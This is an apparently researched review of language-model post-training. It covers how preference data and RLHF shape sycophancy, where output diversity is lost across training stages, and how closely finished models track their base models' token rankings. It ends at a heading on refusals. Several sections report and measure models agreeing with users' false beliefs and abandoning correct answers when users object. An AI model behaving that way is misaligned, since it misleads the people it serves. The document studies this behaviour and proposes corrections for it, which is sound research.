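*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether human raters in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons preferred answers that agreed with the user. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

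In a second experiment, a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive agreeing answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so these percentages don't describe typical pairs of answers.

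The regression did not separate agreeing with a user who is right, which is not a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how valid the user's claim was and how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the claim, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

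| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In 40% to 70% of pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the overall preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right, which weakens the explanation that raters simply want flattery. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is a large exception. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a reward model that agreement is good in general.

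### The covariance condition

The effect of such a preference on a trained model also depends on which answers the model already gives. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition from the KL-penalty formula. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The ideal trained model agrees with probability E[g exp(r/β)] / Z, where Z = E[exp(r/β)] and both averages run over the reference model's answers. Subtracting the reference model's own rate of agreement, E[g], gives

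change in agreement = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

(The paper uses β for the inverse of the KL coefficient.) Since Z is positive, training increases agreement exactly when agreement and exp(r/β) are positively correlated among the reference model's answers. The same equation applies to any other trait, such as length or hedging. When β is large, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β, and its direction depends only on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward.

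For a yes-or-no trait, the equation has a simpler form. Let s be the share of the reference model's answers that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. Then

change in agreement = s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. In the invented example below, agreement earns a higher reward than a bare correction but a lower one than an explained correction, which is the order Sharma and colleagues usually found.

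| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees | 0.30 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Corrects, no explanation | 0.60 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| Corrects and explains | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

At β = 1, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1.91 and Z is 2.15, so agreement rises by 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.81 / 2.15, or about 0.08. Agreement scores better on average because most corrections are bare and score badly. With a smaller β, the rare explained correction outweighs the other answers, and agreement falls below its starting level. More optimisation can therefore reverse the change, but it could also favour sycophancy if the rare high-scoring answers were agreeing ones.

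The factor s(1 − s) is zero if the reference model always agrees or never does, because reweighting its answers then cannot change how often it agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely protected, which is true for moderate rewards, but near-certainty protects it much less when β is small. Suppose a model agrees once in a thousand answers. If m₁/m₀ is 3, training raises that to about three in a thousand. But if every agreeing answer has a reward advantage of 0.7, meaning about two-thirds of raters prefer it, m₁/m₀ is about 1,100 at β = 0.1, and the ideal trained model agrees more than half the time.

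### From rater bias to a reward gap

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. They prove that this average equals the gap between the two groups' average rewards if the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly. If the choices do not fit, the average and the gap can have opposite signs.

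Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward, because differences in reward are log-odds, which become very large when one answer almost always loses. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are reasonable and beat a correction 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.41), while the tenth is absurd and wins 1% of the time (log-odds of −4.60). Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than the correction's. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the win rate is arbitrarily close to 100%.

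However, the gap in average reward determines whether agreement rises or falls only when β is large. In this example, ideal training increases agreement at any β below about 10, because the exponential gives the absurd answers little weight. Developers usually use far smaller values, so a few terrible agreeing answers would not stop a model from learning the reasonable-sounding ones.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The high Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is consistent with this, since users there vote on answers to their own prompts, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

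### Measuring the tilt and selecting against it

To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' published test set. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the results were similar for all three reward models.

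The researchers next divided the prompts by the direction of this tilt and sampled new answers from a different model, an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. As best-of-N sampling chose from more answers, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. This was partly inevitable, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. The result is still informative because the tilt was calculated from average scores for another model's instructed answers, and it correctly predicted the direction of the change in this model.

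A PPO-trained version of the SFT model was also more sycophantic than the SFT model. This is weaker support for the theory because the PPO model was an existing public model rather than one trained for the experiment on the measured rewards.

The instructions may have changed the answers' style as well as their stance. Answers written to support a user are probably more encouraging and less hedged. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured tilt toward agreement may be a preference for style. The largest of the three reward models had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models behind commercial chat models are often much larger and may tilt differently.

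Sharma and colleagues' earlier results with the Claude 2 reward model were mixed. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but reinforcement learning during Claude 2's training made repeating the mistake more common. The theorem allows for this difference because the covariance depends on the starting model's answers, and the two experiments started from different models.

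Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the reward itself and trained models on it. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that led an automated judge to favour sycophantic answers. For each value they trained Llama 3.2 3B twice, once with a judge told to reward the value and once with a judge told to reward its opposite. After 1,000 steps, rewarding the value produced a higher rate of inappropriate agreement than rewarding its opposite for all 20 values, averaging 39.9% against 36.9%. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10, as the theory would suggest. But it was still small, and 20 values chosen at random gave differences in both directions.

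### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction that subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty for each prompt is

λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

if that is positive, and zero otherwise. In the three-answer example at β = 1, λ is 0.35. Lowering the agreeing answer's reward from 1 to 0.65 brings its probability back to exactly 0.30 and leaves the relative probabilities of the two corrections unchanged. Among all models that agree no more often than the reference model, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary trained model, so it gives up as little as possible of what the reward taught.

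A separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also derives a single average penalty. Either version needs a detector for when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees. Users often only imply a view, and an answer can endorse it by leaving things out. Training against an imperfect detector would also reward answers that agree in ways the detector misses. Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting an agreement score reduces sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. But Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, so it is unknown how much it would harm other abilities.

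Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that no amount of preference data can fix sycophancy and that developers should train on prohibitions instead. The paper reports no new experiments, and its claim about preference data is hard to reconcile with reward models that favoured correction on most prompts.

### Sycophancy before preference training

The penalty returns agreement only to the reference model's level, which may already be high. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B). Their three benchmarks tested whether models give up correct answers under pressure, agree with opinions and validate users who ask for personal advice. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training.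 Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

This is strong evidence against preference training as the main source of sycophancy in these models. It doesn't contradict the covariance theorem, which takes the starting level of sycophancy as given and allows changes in either direction. Preference training may also have contributed to that starting level indirectly, because much of the SFT data came from larger models that had been preference-trained.

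Some of the disagreement about where sycophancy begins comes from treating it as a single behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every base model moved towards an answer that someone in the prompt had claimed was right, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. But when a user objected without giving a reason, base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version changed its answer more often than its base model did.

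Yao and colleagues also compared models' high-confidence and low-confidence answers. When the user's objection named an alternative, most post-trained models changed both kinds of answer about equally often. A model can therefore give a correct answer with near certainty when asked neutrally and still often agree with a user who denies it. In the theorem, s is the rate of agreement after the user has spoken, so high confidence when asked neutrally does not guarantee the protection that Shapira and colleagues describe.

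Average rates can also hide changes on individual questions. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave models short moral accounts with a verdict already filled in, then had the user object. They followed 30 lines of open models through 741 checkpoints. The extra rate at which models dropped the verdict under pressure typically changed by about 11 percentage points between the base model and the finished one, up in some lines and down in others. But it was hard to predict from a base model which accounts would lead the finished model to drop the verdict, and models trained differently from the same base dropped it on different accounts. This fits a theorem that applies to each prompt separately, although Huang and Cai did not measure rewards.

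### Sycophancy from pairs that do not reward it

One case challenges the rater-bias explanation more directly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that DPO raised the rate at which OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers from 12% to 32%. Yang and colleagues found that the same stage raised the rate by only 3.3 points, from 60.5%, but they used different questions and more elaborate rebuttals.

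The DPO data do not seem to explain the increase. Chosen and rejected answers each agreed with users about 6% of the time. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. A reward model trained only on such comparisons should give higher scores to answers that correct the premise.

The effect appears to come from which models wrote the answers. In the part of the data with the largest effect, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one on the same test. Training on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in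 the result.

DPO's implicit reward is a plausible explanation. The implicit reward that best fits such labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' probabilities, so it favours whatever the chosen writer does more often than the other, even on kinds of prompts missing from the data. The covariance theorem still applies to this reward, but counting agreeable answers in the training pairs will not show how much the reward favours agreement. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs did not reduce the sycophancy. The paper recommends choosing writers with similar sycophancy rates, for example by having a judge select answers from a large pool of models. Training only on the OLMo 3 pairs whose writers had similar rates increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

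## Comparisons across training stages: where variety is lost

Measuring a model after each training stage, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy, can also show where its answers lose variety. Finished chat models often give less varied answers to the same prompt than their base models do, which researchers call diversity collapse. In several model families, much of this loss comes from SFT, which comes before preference training. The formula for the ideal trained model shows how preference training could also reduce variety.

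### How researchers measure variety

The usual way to measure variety is to sample several answers to one prompt and compare them. For semantic diversity, an embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and answers with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the diversity score is the average distance over all pairs. The score is zero if every answer means the same thing.

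The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. Researchers divide the similarity matrix by the number of answers, compute its eigenvalues (which sum to one) and raise e to the power of their entropy. If 16 answers consist of eight copies each of two unrelated texts, the two nonzero eigenvalues are both 0.5, the score is 2 and the average distance is 0.53. With 15 copies of one text and one unrelated text, the score is 1.26 and the average distance is 0.125.

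Lexical diversity is the number of distinct words and short phrases, usually corrected for length. It can be high when semantic diversity is low, for example if a model gives the same advice in 16 different wordings.

### Early evidence from human preferences

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with RLHF in the classic pipeline. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning, and its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model did not make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model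 alone cannot explain that effect.

Increasing the KL coefficient made the summaries of each post even less varied. The formula predicts the opposite, because a larger coefficient should bring the model closer to the more varied SFT model. On general instructions, the researchers found no clear difference in variety, possibly because their measures suit short texts. They didn't measure the base model, so their results don't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

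Another early study, *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, separated variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole outputs. It found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### Three routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) starts its comparison at the base model and tests 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from three lineages.

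The Think lineage learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data contain about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct lineage answers directly, and its 2.2 million SFT examples come from more sources, including several GPT models. Both lineages then go through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The third lineage, RL-Zero, consists of six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

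The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, general instructions, stories and contested topics. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6, and the researchers removed any written-out reasoning before comparing the answers. The table gives changes in semantic diversity as percentages of the base model's level, averaged over the tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
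| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93 |

The first two rows are linked, because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model. That model had 38% of the base model's diversity, and the second round of SFT raised that figure to 62%. So SFT can also make a model's answers more varied. Karouzos and colleagues credit the wider range of sources, which is plausible, but the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of function calls.

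DPO may have removed little variety from the Think model because little was left. However, it removed about 37% of the variety the Instruct model still had and only about 11% of what the Think model had, so the lower starting level doesn't fully explain the difference. A model that has already lost most of its variety may also give DPO less to act on, since it would rarely write either the best or the worst answers in the data. The preference data also differed, because the Instruct set added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

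The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, which is less impressive given that they also improved much less than the finished Instruct and Think models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model gets 56% right on the first attempt and the RL-Zero models get 50% to 61%. Instruct reaches 80% and Think reaches 93%. A judge model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, which is no better than chance. The loss of variety also depended on the reward. The model trained on instruction-following checks kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and those trained on code kept 88%.

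The models lost variety in meaning more than in wording. In story writing, the Think model's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The effective number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. But the judge preferred the finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a reader who wants a single story is better off. The Think lineage lost the most variety, almost 80%, on contested topics and on questions that invite misconceptions.

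None of these models was trained against a reward model fitted to human preferences. In their DPO pairs, the preferred answer mostly came from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model, and their reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The 4% and 23% in the table therefore don't estimate the effect of RLHF, for which Kirk and colleagues' summaries remain more direct evidence. But the Olmo results do weaken the common argument that RLHF reduces variety because chat models are less varied than their base models. A chat model may have lost most of that variety before it trained on any comparisons.

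### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

When a model stops making mistakes, its answers usually become more similar, and few users would object to that. To distinguish this from a real loss of ideas, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first across all 16 answers and then across only the correct ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that diversity falls from 0.30 to 0.12 among all answers and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct answers. The drops are 0.18 and 0.10, so narrowing among correct answers accounts for about 56% of the loss. The other 44% comes from removing mistakes.

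The share of lost variety that came from narrowing among correct answers differed widely between tasks. It was 83% on instructions with checkable formats and 57% to 64% in mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, it was 38% on the first and less than 10% on the second, where nearly all the lost variety was in wrong programs.

Narrowing reduces the benefit of drawing several answers and taking a majority vote. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4. Much of that difference arises because the Think model is already right 93% of the time, but a comparison at equal accuracy also suggests that narrowing limits the gain. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model that had to skip its reasoning both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15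 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Drawing many answers is also central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches models to solve new problems. Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a trained model has a 90% chance per attempt of solving each of 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest, while its base model has a 5% chance on each of 80% of them. With one attempt, the trained model solves 54% of the problems on average and the base model 4%. With 256 attempts, the trained model solves 60% and the base model 80%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models were often ahead on one attempt but no better than their base models,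 and sometimes worse, when both had many attempts. This suggests that training mostly reweights solutions that the base model could already find, as the formula would imply. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training learns nothing from problems on which every sampled answer fails, but argues that training with a curriculum can extend what a model is able to solve. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as open and notes that base models already backtrack and check their work. Reweighting can still make a large practical difference. If a task needs 100 correct steps in a row, raising the chance of each from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from about 1 in 38,000 to 37%.

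### Can a different prompt restore variety?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time, when the model is in use, cannot fix diversity collapse on their own. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes much of the collapse to typicality bias and reports that changing the prompt recovers about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than for one joke.

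The two-thirds figure comes from one experiment, in which the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 continued poems. The base model's semantic diversity was 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base level. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30% through all the stages, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base level. As in the Think and Instruct lineages, SFT caused the largest drop.

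Karouzos and colleagues did not test this kind of prompt. In their main inference-time experiment, the Think models answered without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 32 points on the tasks with checkable answers, but the variety of answers hardly changed on any task. This is good evidence that the reasoning format did not cause the collapse, but other changes at inference time might still affect variety.

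The results conflict less than the conclusions do. When a user asks for one poem, the probabilities of the possible poems depend on the model's weights, and both papers find them concentrated on a few. Asking for five poems with probabilities is a different request, and it gets more varied answers from the same weights. The new poems could differ from each other in other ways than the base model's poems do, so a diversity score of 66.8% of the base level does not mean that the model has recovered two-thirds of the base model's poems.

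On short questions such as "Name a US state", verbalized sampling produced answer frequencies closer to those in a large collection of pretraining text than ordinary prompts did. This is some evidence that the method brings back the pretraining distribution.

Much of the benefit seems to come from asking for several answers at once. An earlier version of *Verbalized Sampling* gives average diversity scores across many models for three kinds of prompt.

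| Task | One answer | List of five | Five with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a plain list accounts for about 60% to 90% of verbalized sampling's improvement over the single-answer prompt. When people rated how different pairs of jokes were on a four-point scale, the average was 1.83 for the single-answer prompt, 2.93 for the list and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no reliable advantage over asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions with many correct answers and a limit of 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 92% of the correct answers with the plain request and 94% with verbalized sampling. GPT-4o covered 93% with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling.

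### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) helps explain why the two requests give such different results. When asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1. When asked to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

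Raising the temperature would not solve this. For some of these prompts, the top answer's logit was about 14 higher than the runner-up's. A 70–30 split between the two requires shrinking that gap to log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which would take a temperature of about 17. The highest setting available to users is 2.

When asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, the same model gave almost exactly the right proportions. This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the prompt had stated the proportions and the model could mostly repeat them. A test on 100 questions from American opinion surveys is more informative, since the prompts did not contain the survey results. One method asked GPT-4o to answer each question as 100 different people, whose ages, incomes, party loyalties and other traits matched the population. The other asked it for the share of people who would choose each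 option. The error, measured by total variation distance (the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey), was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the direct estimates.

The simulated people were too predictable. When the researchers asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, the answer never changed in 57% of cases. Varying the option order and question wording between calls reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. Jang and colleagues say their descriptive prompt has the same structure as verbalized sampling, and the two methods did about equally well on the survey questions.

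The researchers also checked when the problem appears during training, using the open OLMo-2 models and five simple target distributions. The base model was already a poor random sampler, with an average error of 0.236, and each later stage made it worse. The error rose to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Extra training does not always increase the error. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was pretrained on trillions more tokens, had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

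These results support parts of both positions. As Karouzos and colleagues argue, the weights make it very hard to get varied answers by asking for one at a time. But the weights can still hold information about the range of possible answers, and asking for the whole range can bring it out. This helps someone who wants ten ideas or an estimate of public opinion, but not when thousands of users each ask for one answer in the ordinary way and get nearly the same one.

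### Too little variety compared with what?

Most of these comparisons have used the base model as the standard, but a base model's answers can be more varied than people's. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models' answers with human answers instead. They measure the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They divide the model's value by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means too little variety and a ratio below 1 means too much, or over-dispersion.

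If people split 70–30 between two options, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The ratio is the probability that two of the model's answers agree, divided by that figure. A model that always picks the first option has a ratio of 1/0.58 = 1.72, and a model that picks each option half the time has a ratio of 0.5/0.58 = 0.86. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the model's answers are distributed like people's, because a model that reversed the split to 30–70 would also score 1.

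On questions from three large social surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the programs' structure instead of counting exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did. After enough SFT on human answers, the ratios moved close to 1 on the surveys and towards 1, from above and below, on the programming problems.

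These results fit the Olmo 3 findings. SFT trains a model to match the variety of its data, and the Think lineage's data came from two similar teachers. If the data are answers from many people, the same next-token loss can raise or lower variety to the human level.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that fits the data closely enough is guaranteed to have the right amount of variety. However, two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative when the KL divergence exceeds 1, as it easily can for long answers.

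### Losing the ability to take the other side

A chat model that usually takes one side of an issue can still be useful to people on the other side if it changes its approach when they ask. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training in one direction damages this ability, which they call steerability. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. For six dimensions, they trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end. They used SFT on all three models and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

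With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt expressed no preference, as intended. But as training continued, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. At the start, they could answer from either side when instructed on most questions, but by the end of SFT, Llama 3.1 could do so on almost none. DPO and RLHF also reduced this steerability, and it fell more with a smaller KL coefficient. Steerability declined later when the models wrote free text instead of choosing between two options.

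Only a small share of the failures came from models refusing to take the other side. On most questions where steering failed, the models could no longer tell which of the two answers expressed the requested view. The researchers gave the worst Llama 3.1 models a little further training on that recognition task alone. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained default. This fast recovery suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may just be transfer between similar tasks.

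This limits prompt-based remedies such as verbalized sampling and descriptive prompts, which work only if the model can still recognise the alternatives. Strong one-sided training can remove that ability. However, the experiment was deliberately extreme. Nearly all the training favoured one side, whereas ordinary post-training mixes many aims, so the result does not show how much steerability commercial models have lost.

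Dierking and colleagues also propose adding a penalty to the training objective. The developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, and the penalty discourages departures from those shares. In theory, the odds between two perspectives fall between the odds from ordinary RLHF and the chosen odds, while the relative probabilities of answers within each perspective stay the same. If RLHF would produce one view 99% of the time and the developer wants an even split, a moderate penalty might reduce that view's share to 91%. In two preliminary tests, the method raised the reward on one cultural dimension while moving the balance on another closer to its target.

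## Comparisons of base and finished models: what remains of the pretraining ranking

A finished model may still rank possible continuations much as its base model did, even when its answers have lost most of their variety. Researchers have tested for this by comparing the two models token by token, and by giving finished models tasks whose correct answers are unlikely text. They have also checked whether a finished model's probabilities still match how often it is right.

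### Where a finished model's tokens rank in its base model

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples and got a capable assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training mostly teaches a model what style of text to produce and adds little knowledge. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence. They had a finished model answer 1,000 instructions with greedy decoding. At every position in each answer, they gave the base model the instruction and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the token the finished model had picked.

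The token that Llama-2-7B's chat version chose was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In two other pairs, the finished models had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but not preference training, and they chose tokens outside the base model's top three similarly rarely.

The tokens whose ranking changed were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and words that begin a refusal. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model already ranked most of the tokens for the breed's name, weight and length first. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt with a general instruction and three example answers. With this prompt, some base models matched or outscored chat models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat.

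The token comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are in use. At each position, the base model is given the text the finished model has written so far, and after "Thank you for asking! The" an answer to the question is a likely continuation. The results show that a base model can continue a good answer, but not that it would start one. Comparing ranks also misses changes in probability. If post-training raises a token's probability from 51% to 99.9%, the token still ranks first and counts as unchanged, even though the combined probability of all other tokens has fallen from 49% to 0.1%.

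### How a few tokens change a whole answer

Even if post-training changes few tokens, it can change the ranking of whole answers. In the lightning example, suppose training raises the probability of "Yes" as the first token from 0.60 to 0.95 and leaves every later probability unchanged. The probability of "No, never." falls from 0.36 to 0.045 and that of "Yes, it can." rises from 0.18 to 0.285, so the most probable answer is now a true one.

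A few tokens can greatly change the probability of a long answer. Suppose the base and finished models give the same probabilities to 190 tokens of a 200-token answer, but the base model gives each of the other ten a probability of 0.01 and the finished model gives each 0.9. The whole answer is then 90¹⁰, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, times as likely under the finished model. Those ten tokens, 5% of the answer, account for its entire implicit reward, which is 4.5 at a β of 0.1.

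*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tests the effect of such tokens by swapping them between models. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained on verifiable rewards, so its results concern mathematics rather than human preferences. The paper measures change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. This divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions under one training recipe, SimpleRL, and at more than 83% under DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger updates.

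The team then had one model write an answer but took the next token from the other model wherever the two strongly disagreed. The table shows accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, with the share of swapped tokens in brackets.

| Recipe | Base model | Base with some trained-model tokens | Trained model | Trained with some base-model tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
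| SimpleRL | 8.2% | over 25% (3.9%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% (5%) |
| DAPO | 8.2% | over 44% (7.8%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% (10.1%) |

Most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable in context, but enough of them together made the solution go wrong. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so the gains came from many small differences in token choice. Even where the models disagreed, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and 90% with SimpleRL. Training had therefore mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. However, the base model could not have made these improvements alone, because the experiment relied on the trained model to identify where to swap tokens and which ones to use.

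SFT on the same base model changed many more positions, and the changes were spread throughout the response. Lin and colleagues found few changes even in models trained with SFT alone, but they counted only changes in rank.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can improve results by making a model more likely to write short cues that already set off reasoning in the base model. A cue's effect need not come from its meaning. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in training data to show that an instruction's effect can depend on the text it has appeared with.

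*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from a related result, in which SFT on 1,000 examples brought a model's reasoning to the level of OpenAI's o1-preview. It argues that no amount of post-training can produce an ability the base model lacks. Success with so few examples is good evidence that the base model already had much of the ability, but it doesn't show what far more post-training could add.

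### Refusals and the first few tokens

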